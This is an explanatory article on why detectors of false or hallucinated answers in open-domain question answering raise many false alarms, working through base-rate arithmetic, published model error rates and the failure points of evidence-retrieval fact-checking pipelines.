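# False alarms in detecting hallucination and falsehood in open-domain question answering

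## What is a semi-manual early warning for false answers?

In a semi-manual early warning for false answers, software flags answers that may be false or self-contradictory, and people check the flags. The term is a description, not the name of a particular product or method. In open-domain question answering, a language model (a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce text) answers questions without being given a document to answer from. Whether an answer is correct depends on facts about the world, and its wording may not show that it is false. The main weakness of these arrangements is the false alarm, which is a flag on a correct answer.

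The ordinary open-domain question "How tall is the Eiffel Tower?" has more than one correct answer. The Council on Vertical Urbanism's *Eiffel Tower* page lists 330 metres to the tip, including antennas, 300 metres to the architectural top, excluding antennas, and 276 metres to the highest occupied floor. The correct answer also changes over time. Archinect's *The Eiffel Tower has grown a bit taller for the second time* (2022) reports that the tower was 312 metres tall when new and reached 324 metres with an antenna added in 2000. Reuters' *Eiffel Tower grows six metres after new antenna attached* (2022) reports that another antenna raised it to 330 metres in March 2022, and that the height of the pinnacle had changed numerous times before. QuizzClub's trivia page *How tall is the Eiffel Tower?* still gives the old figure of 324 metres.

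### From an answer to a confirmed error

Suppose the model answers "330 metres". A detector, which is software that scores how likely an answer is to be false, then checks it. *ChainPoll* (Friel and Sanyal, 2023) describes a simple detector. A second language model receives the answer and a detailed instruction to reason in writing about whether it contains a hallucination, then give a yes or a no. This is repeated several times, typically five, and the score is the share of "yes" verdicts. Five runs allow six possible scores, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. Friel and Sanyal assume only that an error is more likely when the score is higher, so a score of 0.6 does not mean a 60% chance that the answer is false.

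The operator then picks a threshold, and the detector flags every answer that scores above it. With the threshold at 0.5, three "yes" verdicts out of five are enough for a flag. At 0.3, two are enough, so the detector catches more false answers but also sends more correct ones to the reviewer. The best threshold depends on how many flags people have time to check and how much harm a missed error does.

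Finally, a person looks up the facts and decides whether the flagged answer is false. If it is false, it counts as a confirmed error, and if it is correct, the flag was a false alarm. Some flags stay undecided, and reviewers also make mistakes.

The arrangement needs a detector because, as Friel and Sanyal point out, nobody can write down in advance the right response to everything that users of a live service may ask. It also needs human review because the detector can be wrong. In *A Systematic Literature Review on Hallucination Detection Methods in LLMs*, Bestetti, Zhang and Stefanidis (2026) examined 50 studies of open-domain detection and found that 17 used a language model as the judge. They warn that such a judge can pass a false claim or flag a correct one if it lacks the knowledge it needs or shares the biases of the model under test. For example, a judge whose training text ends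 before March 2022 can't reliably tell whether "330 metres" is right.

OpenAI did something similar by hand before it released GPT-4. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company collected real-world data flagged as not factual, reviewed it, and compiled a "factual" set from it "where it was possible to do so". It then assessed the model's output against that set. OpenAI was testing a model rather than monitoring one in use, but the data was likewise flagged first and then reviewed. The qualification "where it was possible" suggests that some of the flagged material had no settled answer.

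Before any of this, an operator has to choose whether to score whole answers or single claims, a claim being one checkable statement taken from an answer. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) uses the question of who won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature. A model answers that Haruki Murakami won it for novels about alienation and surrealism. The claim about the prize is false, since Jon Fosse won, but the claim about the subject of Murakami's novels is true. The result is one error out of one answer, or one out of two claims. If the operator changes the unit partway through, the error rate will shift for a reason unrelated to the model.

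### Catching one answer and watching the model

An early warning can serve two purposes. One is to stop a particular false answer before somebody relies on it. For this purpose, each flag matters individually, because a false alarm delays a correct answer and takes a reviewer's time, while a missed error reaches the user.

The other job is to notice that a model has begun to err more often, perhaps after an update. For this, the running count of confirmed errors matters more than any single flag. If reviewers confirm 60 errors one week and 90 the next, on the same volume of questions, something may have changed. False alarms will not hide the change, because reviewers have already removed them from the count, but they still take up reviewers' time. The count leaves out false answers that the detector missed, so it is not the total number of errors. It tracks the model's performance only as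 long as the detector, the threshold and the kind of question stay the same.

Of these factors, the kind of question is the hardest to keep constant. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025) groups real dialogues by topic and reports a hallucination rate for each, including 60% for mathematics and number problems and 17% for professional emails and business writing. At those rates, if mathematics questions grow from one-fifth to half of a service's queries and the rest are emails, the overall error rate rises from 26% to 39% with no change in the model. The grouping is rough because it is based on the first query of each dialogue, but the rates differ enough between topics that an operator should compare counts within a topic before concluding that the model has become less accurate.

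### Falsehood, hallucination and self-contradiction

The meaning of "hallucination" has changed more than once. Liu and colleagues trace the term from machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the source text, to summarization, where it meant anything the document did not support, even if true. Many recent works use it for fluent content that is factually wrong. These definitions can conflict, as one of Liu and colleagues' examples shows. A model receives a passage that places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street, and a user asks where Holmes lives. The model replies that he is a fictional character with no real address. A summarization researcher might call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while a researcher in open-domain question answering might not, because it is true.

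Some researchers separate hallucination from factuality. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) follows a distinction in which factuality needs an outside authority to judge it, while hallucination is a mismatch between the response and the evidence the model was supposed to use. In its broad sense, hallucination is content that a model states as fact but that is false or not supported by its given source. Open-domain question answering has no given source, so hallucination there means falsehood.

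A false answer is not necessarily a lie, because a liar believes otherwise and means to deceive, and a wrong height for a tower is evidence of neither. *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?* (2023) divides factual errors into grounded ones, which may come from fallacies in the training data, such as the claim that people use only 10% of their brains, and ungrounded ones. It uses "hallucination" only for fabricated text that has no grounding in the training data, so a model that repeats the 10% myth produces a falsehood without hallucinating. The same would be true of a model that had picked up a tower height of "324 metres" from an old page. The origin of the error makes no difference to an early warning, because a flag concerns only whether the answer is true.

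An unsupported claim is not necessarily false. In an example from *The Map of Misbelief* (2025), the input text gives 2001 as the year Google was founded, and the model's response gives 1998. The response contradicts its source but is correct. Other claims go beyond the source without contradicting it, and some of those are true as well. Liu and colleagues allow for this by labelling each claim true, false or unknown and counting only the false ones as hallucinations. For matters of fact, Bestetti and colleagues define hallucination more broadly, to include content that "cannot be confirmed as accurate". A detector built to that definition will flag true claims that nobody has written up, and these flags are false alarms if the aim is to find falsehoods. The three labels suit an early warning better, since they also let reviewers mark a flagged claim as unknown when they cannot settle it.

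Self-contradiction is a narrower term for two statements by the same model that cannot both be true of the same thing at the same time. Detectors look for signs of it by having the model answer again. SelfCheckGPT, as Friel and Sanyal describe it, measures how well an answer agrees with other answers to the same prompt, 20 of them in its main experiments. ChatProtect has the model produce a second version of each sentence and checks it against the first. When two statements contradict each other, at least one must be false, but the contradiction alone does not show which.

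The condition "of the same thing at the same time" is easy to overlook. If a model answers "330 metres" once and "300 metres" the next time, both figures are correct, because the first includes antennas and the second does not. "324 metres" and "330 metres" are also both correct if the first refers to 2010 and the second to 2023. A detector that compares only the numbers will flag both pairs as contradictions.

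### Open domain and closed domain

OpenAI used the terms "closed-domain hallucination" and "open-domain hallucination" in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* in March 2023. A closed-domain hallucination occurs when a model told to use only the information in a given context makes up something that isn't there, such as a detail in a summary that is missing from the article. An open-domain hallucination is a confident false statement about the world, made without reference to any particular input. In October 2023, Friel and Sanyal adopted both terms, citing OpenAI's report, and built two versions of ChainPoll, "Correctness" for false claims about the world and "Adherence" for departures from a reference text.

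Which term applies depends on the set-up, so the same question can fall under either. TriviaQA, a collection of quiz questions, began as a reading test with documents attached, but Friel and Sanyal, like others before them, used only the questions to test what a model could recall. The tower question can also be used both ways. If the model is given the QuizzClub page and must answer from it, "324 metres" is faithful to the source and "330 metres" is not. If the model has no page and the question means the tower's height to the tip today, "330 metres" is correct and "324 metres" is false.

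A supplied text also gives the checker something definite to check against. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) argues that if one can verify a closed-domain error from the source and the output, one can filter it out, so there is no clear statistical reason why such errors must occur. It finds OpenAI's results consistent with this. On the company's internal evaluations, GPT-4 at launch scored 29 percentage points higher than the latest GPT-3.5 model at avoiding closed-domain hallucinations, and 19 points higher at avoiding open-domain ones. Those gains come from different tests, so the difference between them is weak evidence about which kind of error is easier to remove.

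Bestetti and colleagues count a detection method as open-domain even if it looks up evidence after the model answers, for instance in Wikipedia, as long as the source of truth was not part of the model's input. Eleven of their 50 studies retrieve evidence in this way. The detector's result then depends on which page it finds, and a page giving the height of the Eiffel Tower, for example, may be years out of date.

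### The four outcomes of a check

The question "How tall is the Eiffel Tower today, to the tip?" is worded to have one correct answer. A check of any reply has four possible outcomes.

| | The answer is false ("324 metres") | The answer is correct ("330 metres") |
|---|---|---|
| **The detector flags it** | Detected error | False alarm |
| **The detector does not flag it** | Missed error | Correct answer left alone |

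Sorting real answers into the columns takes a reference label, a verdict, usually a human one, against which researchers score the detector. Four proportions then describe how things stand:

- The *false-alarm rate* is the share of correct answers that the detector flags. Statisticians call it the false positive rate.
- The *detection rate* is the share of false answers that the detector flags, also known as recall or the true positive rate.
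- *Precision* is the share of flags that are right.
- *Prevalence*, or the base rate, is the share of all answers that are false.

The false-alarm rate is the share of correct answers that a detector flags. People often confuse it with the share of flags that are wrong, but either can be high while the other is low. In one hypothetical case, a service gives 1,000 answers, 50 of them false, and its detector flags 40 of the false answers and 95 of the 950 correct ones. The false-alarm rate is 10%, but 95 of the 135 flags, or 70%, are wrong. In another, a very bad model gives 900 false answers in 1,000, and the detector flags 720 of them and 50 of the 100 correct answers. The false-alarm rate is 50%, but only 50 of the 770 flags, about 6%, are wrong.

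A reviewer who sees only flagged answers can work out what share of the flags are wrong, but not the false-alarm rate. That rate also depends on how many correct answers were not flagged, and someone has to check a sample of unflagged answers to estimate that number.

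## Why are most flags wrong when most answers are right?

In the hypothetical service, 950 answers were correct and 50 were false. The detector flagged a small share of the correct answers and a large share of the false ones, but because there were nineteen times as many correct answers, false alarms easily outnumbered the errors it caught.

### The precision formula

Call the prevalence of false items p, the detection rate T and the false-alarm rate F, and suppose that the detector checks N items. Of these, pN are false, and the detector flags a share T of them, which gives pTN detected errors. The other (1 − p)N items are correct, and the detector flags a share F of them, which gives (1 − p)FN false alarms. Dividing the detected errors by all the flags gives the precision, and N cancels out:

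precision = pT / (pT + (1 − p)F)

The same relation is sometimes easier to use as odds. For every false alarm, the number of detected errors is

(p / (1 − p)) × (T / F)

The fraction p / (1 − p) depends on the model and on what people ask it, while T / F depends mainly on the detector and its threshold. With T at 80% and F at 10%, a flag multiplies the odds that an item is false by eight. In the same hypothetical service, the odds rise from 1:19 to 8:19. A flag is therefore informative even though most flags are wrong, because a flagged item has about a 30% chance of being false, compared with 5% for all items.

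### The base-rate fallacy in alarm systems

The classic statement of this problem for alarm systems is a computer security paper, Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). It begins with a medical test for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. The test gives the right result for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy ones. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because the healthy people who test positive far outnumber the sick. Most people guess much higher because they focus on the test's accuracy and overlook the disease's rarity, an error called the base-rate fallacy.

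Axelsson then imagines a small computer installation that produces a million log records a day. Two intrusions a day each leave traces in ten records, so 20 records in a million contain traces of an intrusion. Even if the detector catches every intrusion, its false-alarm rate must be as low as one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be right. Cutting the detection rate to 70% lowers that share only to 58%. Raising the false-alarm rate to one in 1,000 lowers it to about 2%, even with perfect detection. Axelsson concludes that the false-alarm rate is what limits an intrusion detector.

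How many wrong alarms people will tolerate is less certain. Axelsson assumes that a security officer can cope if about half of the alarms are wrong, though he considers even this optimistic. Research on power stations, paper mills and large ships suggested to him that most operators would have stopped trusting the device at that level. He knew of no such experiments in computer security, so the 50% figure is a rule of thumb. He calls it a false-alarm rate, but it is the share of alarms that are wrong.

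*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* points out that acting on every signal is costly when so many are false, but ignoring the signals makes the system useless. It proposes rules for waiting before responding.

In *Small hallucinations, big problems*, Kucharski applies the same arithmetic to a language model that searches the day's news reports for a rare event. The event has a 1 in 1,000 chance of appearing on a given day, and the model is wrong 1% of the time, whether or not the event is there. When the model reports the event, it is wrong ten times out of eleven. Kucharski adds that if an organisation tracks many such events, checking each report soon uses up the time the model saved.

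False answers are much more common than intrusions or once-in-a-decade news, so with the same error rates, a smaller share of a falsehood detector's flags would be wrong. How much smaller depends on how often answers are false in ordinary use, which outsiders can rarely measure.

### How often are ChatGPT's claims false?

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card*, the safety report released with the model in August 2025, gives one of the few error rates for ordinary use. OpenAI had its models answer prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations, with web browsing enabled. A second language model, also with web access, extracted the factual claims from each answer and looked for major and minor errors. OpenAI calls the resulting error rate a hallucination rate, where "hallucination" means falsehood.

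| Model | Claims with any error | Answers with at least one major error | Correct claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| OpenAI o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

The thinking version of GPT-5, which reasons at length before it answers, made errors in about a third as many of its claims as o3, the model it replaced. The two columns of error rates measure different things because a minor error counts against a claim but not against an answer.

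To validate the grader, OpenAI had people independently assess the claims it had extracted, and they agreed with the grader on 75% of them. Staff then inspected disagreements by hand and found that the grader tended to identify more real errors than the people had. OpenAI took this as grounds for confidence in the grader. The finding is plausible, because a grader that searches the web for every claim may well find errors that a hurried person misses. But the company was judging a test of its own models, and the card does not give the number of disagreements that staff inspected.

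A disagreement rate of 25% is also hard to reconcile with a prevalence of 4.5%. If the grader had marked 4.5% of the validation claims wrong, it could have disagreed with the people on a quarter of the claims only if they had marked at least a fifth of them wrong. That would not fit OpenAI's account unless most of those human verdicts were mistakes. More likely, the validation sample contained a larger share of claims that the grader had marked wrong, perhaps because OpenAI selected for them. In that case, the 75% agreement is weak evidence of how the grader performs on ordinary traffic. Some of the 4.5% may also be the grader's own false alarms. Correcting for them requires the grader's detection and false-alarm rates, and without those the figure is best read as a rough estimate.

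Later figures from OpenAI suggest that the prevalence has stayed low or fallen further. *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published in December for GPT-5.2, again used prompts representative of ChatGPT conversations and found the thinking version on par with its predecessors or slightly better. With browsing on, fewer than 1% of its claims were wrong in each of five fields, including law, finance and current news. These are selected topics, and the grader and prompts may have differed from those used in August, so the drop from 4.5% to under 1% does not establish an improvement.

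OpenAI's launch page, *Introducing GPT-5.2* (2025), counts whole answers. With search on, 93.9% of answers from GPT-5.2 Thinking had no errors, compared with 91.2% for GPT-5.1 Thinking. Without search, the figure for GPT-5.2 Thinking was 88.0%. Turning search on roughly halved the share of answers with an error, from 12.0% to 6.1%, so the prevalence of errors can differ considerably between two products that use the same model. The page warns that other models detected these errors and may make errors themselves.

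Several of OpenAI's 2026 system cards measure factual errors on harder material. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) and *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) use conversations in which users had reported a factual error by an earlier model, and both caution that these do not represent ordinary traffic. The *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) adds difficult medical, legal and financial questions and conversations heavy in factual content, and warns that its values "do not reflect production prevalence". These tests help compare models, but their error rates would greatly overestimate p for a service with everyday users.

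The GPT-5.6 card estimates how often the model would fabricate facts in ordinary ChatGPT use, as part of a wider test for misbehaviour. OpenAI describes the rate as very low and adds that the model it uses to judge this category has lower precision. It doesn't say why, but under the formula, precision is low for a rare behaviour unless the judge's false-alarm rate is very small. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI suspected that its process for removing personal details from conversations may have produced false positives in the same category.

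### What a better model does to the flags

Suppose an operator runs one detector on 10,000 claims from each of four sources, and assume that it flags 80% of false claims and 10% of true ones. In the table below, the 1% row is close to the upper limit for GPT-5.2 in its five fields. The two middle rows use the prevalence of false claims that OpenAI measured for gpt-5-thinking and o3. The last row is a test set that a researcher has built so that half the claims are false.

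| Prevalence | False claims | Detected errors | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 80 | 990 | 7% |
| 4.5% | 450 | 360 | 955 | 27% |
| 12.7% | 1,270 | 1,016 | 873 | 54% |
| 50% | 5,000 | 4,000 | 500 | 89% |

The detector is the same in every row, but a team that tested it on the half-false set would find that nine in ten flags were correct, and after installing it on gpt-5-thinking would find that about one in four were. On real benchmarks, the share of false answers can also be close to half. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, gpt-5-thinking without web access had a hallucination rate of 40%, about nine times its rate for claims in ChatGPT traffic. At that rate, 84% of the detector's flags would be correct.

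A better model makes the same detector's flags less trustworthy. When the operator replaces o3 with gpt-5-thinking, the number of flags falls from 1,889 to 1,315. But detected errors fall by about two-thirds, while false alarms rise slightly because there are more correct claims to flag. A reviewer who used to check about two flags for each confirmed error now checks nearly four. At an error prevalence of 1%, the reviewer would check more than thirteen. The reviewer may think the detector has got worse, although only the model has changed.

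This assumes that T and F stay the same from one model to the next, which they may not. If the better model has stopped making obvious errors, its remaining errors are probably harder to detect. If T fell to 60%, precision at 4.5% prevalence would be 22% instead of 27%. Precision could also be higher than 27%, for instance if the better model states its correct claims more precisely and the detector flags fewer of them.

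Unflagged claims are much more likely to be true. When 4.5% of claims are false, the detector does not flag 8,685 claims, and 90 of those, about 1%, are false. This rate is low mostly because 95.5% of the model's claims were correct to begin with. Axelsson notes the same effect in intrusion detection, where the absence of an alarm is reliable largely because intrusions are rare.

To reach a precision of 50%, the detector must produce as many detected errors as false alarms, so pT must equal (1 − p)F. Solving for the false-alarm rate gives

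F = pT / (1 − p) = (0.045 × 0.80) / 0.955 ≈ 3.8%

The operator would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 10% to 3.8% without losing any detections. For nine flags in ten to be right, the rate would have to be about 0.4%. If only 1% of answers are wrong, the rate would have to be 0.8% for even half the flags to be right.

Catching more errors improves precision much less than reducing false alarms does. If the detector at 4.5% prevalence caught every false claim but still flagged 10% of correct ones, its precision would rise only from 27% to 32%. Halving the false-alarm rate to 5% instead would raise it to 43%. Raising the threshold lowers F, but it usually lowers T too. If T fell to 50%, F would have to fall to 2.4% before half of the flags were right.

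### From single claims to whole answers

These calculations concern single claims, but people read whole answers, and a reviewer may have to open any answer that contains a flag. Each claim in it is another chance for a false alarm. If the detector wrongly flags a correct claim with probability F, it passes that claim with probability 1 − F. When the mistakes are independent, it passes all n claims of a fully correct answer with probability (1 − F)ⁿ. The chance of at least one false alarm is therefore

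1 − (1 − F)ⁿ

Answers from gpt-5-thinking held 7.2 correct claims on average, so eight claims is a realistic length. If a detector wrongly flags 5% of correct claims (F = 5%), the chance that it flags a fully correct eight-claim answer is 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34%. At F = 10%, the chance is 57%. To keep it to 5%, the operator would need an F of about 0.6%.

Precision can be low even when a detector catches every error. OpenAI found that 93.9% of answers from GPT-5.2 Thinking with search were free of errors, or 939 out of 1,000. If each answer has eight claims, a detector with F at 5% would flag about 316 of those 939. Even if it also flagged all 61 answers that contain an error, about 84% of the flagged answers would be error-free.

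Longer answers make this worse. At twelve claims, the detector would flag 46% of fully correct answers, so a model update that only makes answers longer can raise the number of false alarms. Real errors add up in the same way. In conversations where users had reported errors, OpenAI found that GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but its answers contained an error only 3% less often. OpenAI says this is because GPT-5.5 tends to make more claims per answer.

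The 34% figure assumes that the detector's mistakes on different claims are independent, but detectors often make related mistakes. Suppose an answer about the Eiffel Tower contains three claims: the tower is 330 metres tall, it gained a new antenna in 2022, and the antenna added six metres. A judge whose knowledge ends in 2021 may flag all three for the same reason. Related mistakes like these concentrate false alarms in fewer answers. If the eight claims behaved like four independent pairs, with both claims in a pair flagged or passed together, the detector would flag about 19% of fully correct answers. If it always flagged all eight claims or none, it would flag 5%.

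At F = 5%, a fully correct eight-claim answer receives 0.4 false alarms on average, whatever the correlation between mistakes. Each affected answer has about 1.2 false alarms on average if mistakes are independent, and eight if they are perfectly correlated. Correlated false alarms are easier to review because one look-up can often settle several flags. If mistakes are spread more evenly than chance would spread them, up to 40% of these answers could be affected. An operator who knows only the false-alarm rate per claim can therefore conclude only that the rate for eight-claim answers is between 5% and 40%, and has to check a sample of fully correct answers to find the actual rate.

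## Why do checks against retrieved evidence flag true claims?

Some detectors look up evidence before they judge a claim, so they don't have to rely on old training data. This should reduce false alarms, but a true claim can still be flagged because of a mistake at any of the several steps that lead to a "supported" verdict. If there were five steps and each independently mishandled 2% of true claims, the detector would flag about 10% of true claims (1 − 0.98⁵). At that rate, about three in four flags would be wrong in the earlier example, where 4.5% of claims were false. For half of the flags to be right, each step could mishandle only about 0.8% of true claims.

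### From FActScore to current pipelines

FActScore, which Min, Krishna and colleagues introduced in 2023, set the pattern for this kind of check. A language model splits a generated biography into short statements of one fact each, and a checker compares each statement with Wikipedia. The score is the share of statements that Wikipedia supports. In 2024, Wei and colleagues introduced SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, which searches Google instead and first rewrites each statement so that it makes sense on its own. A pipeline of this type has six steps:

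1. Split the answer into claims.
2. Restore the context that each claim lost in the split, for example by replacing "it" with a name.
3. Search for evidence.
4. Select the passages that the judge will read.
5. Have the judge, usually a language model, decide whether the passages support the claim.
6. Turn the verdict into a flag or no flag.

Later systems keep most of this sequence but correct parts of it. In *Beyond Precision*, Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026) object that such scores don't measure what an answer leaves out, so their pipeline also extracts the facts that a good answer should contain. Their method of extracting claims comes from VeriScore (Song et al., 2024), which produces self-contained claims from the start and so merges the first two steps. Their judge also separates claims that the evidence contradicts from claims that it merely fails to support, which matters a great deal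 for false alarms. FIRE (Xie et al., 2025) drops the fixed order and lets the judge run another search when it is unsure.

### Splitting the answer and restoring its context

A true answer can be flagged because the step that splits it into claims drops a qualifier. For example, "In 2010, the Eiffel Tower was 324 metres tall" is true, but without the date it becomes "The Eiffel Tower is 324 metres tall", which is false today. A judge with good evidence will correctly mark that claim false, even though the original answer was true. Dropping "about", "to the tip" or "according to the manufacturer" can have the same effect.

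Restoring context can also introduce errors. Suppose an answer says, "The tower received a new antenna in 2000. It then reached 324 metres." Before the second sentence can be checked, the rewriting step must replace "It" with a noun. If it chooses the antenna instead of the tower, the pipeline will look for evidence of a 324-metre antenna and find none.

These mistakes are hard to catch later, because a reviewer who sees only the rewritten claim and the evidence will agree with the judge and confirm an error that the model never made. The reviewer also needs to see the original sentence.

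### Searching and selecting passages

A search often misses the evidence that would support a true claim. In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the relevant evidence different search methods found. On SciFact, a set of expert-written biomedical claims, the best method found 73% of the relevant evidence within the first five results. The best figure was 13% on AVeriTeC, a set of real-world claims from fact-checking websites, and 12% on ClimateCheck, which pairs social-media posts about the climate with 394,269 scientific abstracts.

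Checks against retrieved evidence flag some true claims because the claims are worded differently from the sources that support them. In one of Usmanova and colleagues' examples, a post opens with "LOL" and says that the ice caps are "disappearing fast". The claim is true, but it shares no words with the abstract that supports it. The search returned a paper on sea-surface temperature instead, and the model judged the evidence insufficient. The same can happen in formal writing when a claim uses "inhibits" to describe a drug's effect on tumour growth and the abstract uses "suppresses".

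Finding only part of the evidence may not be enough to verify a true claim. Verifying that the Arctic is warming twice as fast as the global average required two Wikipedia passages, but the search returned one. Incomplete evidence can also appear to contradict a true claim. When the claim was that a vaccine candidate reduced symptomatic COVID-19 by 90%, the search found a report on a different arm of the trial, where the figure was 70%, and the model judged the claim refuted.

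The evidence may also be out of date. If a search returns both the old and the new height of the Eiffel Tower and the selection step keeps only the old one, the judge will probably refute a correct answer. If it keeps both, the judge has to detect that one page is older or report a conflict. Current systems are poor at reporting conflicts. Two of the four datasets have a label for conflicting evidence, and no model scored above 0.22 on that label by F1, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1.

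### Reading the evidence

A judge can reject a true claim even when it has the right evidence. In *Frame-Guided Synthetic Claim Generation for Automatic Fact-Checking Using High-Volume Tabular Data* (2026), a language model wrote claims from tables of figures and was allowed to round the numbers so that the claims sounded natural. Two other models, Llama 3.3 and Qwen3, then checked the claims against the data. Llama 3.3 often called a claim false if it contained any rounding, until the researchers changed its instructions. Most of Qwen3's "false" verdicts also came from minor rounding differences.

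Some judges lean towards "refuted" across a whole topic. In ClimateFEVER, a set of claims about the climate, fewer than 20% of the claims are labelled "refuted". Llama 3.1 70B gave that verdict on more than 85% of the claims, so at least three-quarters of its "refuted" verdicts must have been wrong.

### When "not enough information" counts as false

Most judges can also return a verdict that the evidence does not settle whether a claim is true. The operator has to decide whether to flag these claims. If they are flagged, the true ones become false alarms; otherwise, the false ones are missed.

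| Verdict and rule | The claim is true | The claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | Correct claim left alone | Missed error |
| Refuted | False alarm | Detected error |
| Not enough information, flagged | False alarm | Detected error |
| Not enough information, not flagged | Correct claim left alone | Missed error |

FActScore and its successors count only supported claims as successes. This is a reasonable way to measure how well evidence backs an answer, but a poor test for falsehood. When Jafari and colleagues ran six models through their pipeline, "not supported" was the largest group of claims for every model on all three sets of questions. In biographies checked against Wikipedia, the evidence supported an average of 6% to 14% of an answer's claims, depending on the model. A detector that flagged every claim the evidence didn't support would flag about nine in ten. For answers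 to LongFact's questions on 38 topics, checked against evidence from Google, it would flag 61% to 71% of claims.

It is unlikely that nearly all of those biographical claims were false. The models made 2.5 to 3.3 claims for every fact the pipeline extracted from the evidence, so the evidence probably didn't cover every true claim. An operator can avoid this problem by putting undecided claims on a separate list instead of flagging them, but someone then has to check the list or accept its errors.

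### Following 293 claims from evidence to verdict

An overall accuracy figure does not show which step caused an error. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) therefore saved everything their judge read and followed the evidence through the pipeline. They used 100 claims from FEVER (statements based on Wikipedia), 93 from FEVER 2.0 (claims written to mislead automatic checkers) and 100 from AVeriTeC. The reference labels mark 84 of the 293 claims as true, 131 as false, and 78 as having insufficient or conflicting evidence.

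The judge was Qwen 3.5, a fairly small open model with 9 billion parameters. It checked every claim under two conditions. In the first, the search covered a small store of only the evidence the human annotators had used, such as 46 passages for all the FEVER claims. In the second, the search covered a full collection of 20.8 million Wikipedia passages or, for AVeriTeC, 55 million passages from archived web documents.

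With the small stores, a single search retrieved the complete evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any, but accuracy was only 81% on FEVER, 74% on FEVER 2.0 and 65% on AVeriTeC. The most common error on claims with evidence was to answer "not enough information" when the reference label was true or false. This happened 34 times, and the judge had the complete evidence in 33 of those cases. It abstained in 15 of the 33, and in the other 18 it gave a verdict that the system's validation rules overturned.

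When the judge abstained, it seemed to apply a stricter standard of proof than the annotators did. One passage describes *Conquest of the Planet of the Apes* as a science-fiction film, and the judge did not count this as refuting the claim that it is a horror film. Four AVeriTeC claims came from satirical or fabricated news sites. The annotators counted that as a refutation, but the judge abstained on the grounds that the passages did not cover the event itself. Four other claims needed a further step, such as dividing two numbers to check a percentage. These groupings are tentative because Claude proposed them and no independent person validated them.

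The validation rules are meant to stop the system from giving a verdict that it cannot tie to a passage. One rule requires at least one passage that clearly supports or refutes the claim on its own. In two cases, this rule rejected a correct verdict because two passages supported the claim together and the judge marked each as partial support. Another rule orders an extra review when a claim contains a reporting verb such as "said" or "declared". It sent the claim "35% of revenue goes to states" to review because it treated "states" as a verb. These extra reviews withheld ten verdicts, seven of which were correct.

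The judge's verdict was right in 10 of the 18 overturned cases. In five others, the judge correctly concluded in its written reasoning that the claim was false, but then entered "supported". The rules flagged the inconsistency but could only change the verdict to "not enough information". Pavlíček and colleagues note that deriving the verdict from the judge's ratings of the passages would have given the right answer in all five.

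### False alarms or misses?

Of the 34 claims wrongly labelled "not enough information", at least 27 were false and at least six were true. An operator who flags only refuted claims misses the 27 false ones and raises no false alarms among the 34. Flagging "not enough information" as well catches those 27 but raises false alarms on the six true claims.

AVeriTeC shows the trade-off most clearly. With the small stores, the system judged 17 of the 21 true claims supported and answered "not enough information" on the other four. It refuted 42 of the 66 false claims and answered "not enough information" on 19. Flagging only refuted claims gives a detection rate of 64% with no false alarms. Flagging every claim not judged supported raises the detection rate to at least 92%, but also raises the false-alarm rate to 19%. If those rates held for a chatbot with 4.5% false claims, fewer than one in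 five flagged claims would be false.

Twenty-one true claims are too few to establish that the stricter rule causes no false alarms. Even a rule with a 13% false-alarm rate would produce none in a sample of that size about one time in twenty. Pavlíček and colleagues had also used all 293 claims while developing the system, so results on new claims may differ. Repeating the small-store run with identical inputs to the judge also changed 20 of the 293 verdicts.

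With the full collections, accuracy fell by 19 points on FEVER, 17 on FEVER 2.0 and 29 on AVeriTeC. On AVeriTeC, the number of true claims judged supported fell from 17 to 14, and false claims judged refuted fell from 42 to 20. Flagging only refuted claims would catch 30% of the false ones instead of 64%. Flagging every claim without a "supported" verdict would raise up to seven false alarms on 21 true claims, compared with four before.

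On the two Wikipedia sets, the system did about as well as before on claims labelled true or false. Nearly all of the loss came from claims labelled "not enough information". The small stores often held nothing about these claims, so the system could easily abstain correctly. The search of the full Wikipedia found related pages, and the judge supported or refuted 48 of the 65 claims. Each "refuted" verdict would raise a flag, but nobody has checked which of these claims are true, so they cannot be sorted into false alarms and detected errors. The fall in accuracy on Wikipedia is therefore weak evidence about either.

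More of the errors also involved missing evidence when the system used the full collections. Among claims with annotated evidence, the system made 62 errors with the small stores, and in 56 of them the judge had the complete evidence. With the full collections it made 90 errors. In 37 of those, the collection lacked some of the reference evidence, in 28 the search failed to find all of it, and in 20 the judge received the evidence. The comparison is imperfect because, for AVeriTeC, the full-collection count records only whether the judge received a passage from each cited page, which may not have been the relevant passage.

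### Events after the judge's training data

A judge may also flag true claims about recent events because its training data may be out of date. *LLMLagBench* (2025), a test that estimates when a model's knowledge ends, includes a question about when the boxer George Foreman died. He died on 21 March 2025, but a model with older training data might answer that he is still alive. The same model, acting as a judge without current evidence, could flag the true claim that he has died.

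An operator can't count on a judge to abstain when a claim is too recent for it to assess. In *LLMLagBench*, the share of questions past their knowledge cutoff that models refused to answer ranged from 13% for Gemma 3-4B to 99% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. *CANDY* (2025), which tests models on Chinese misinformation, found that on average they acknowledged their cutoff date less than 30% of the time.

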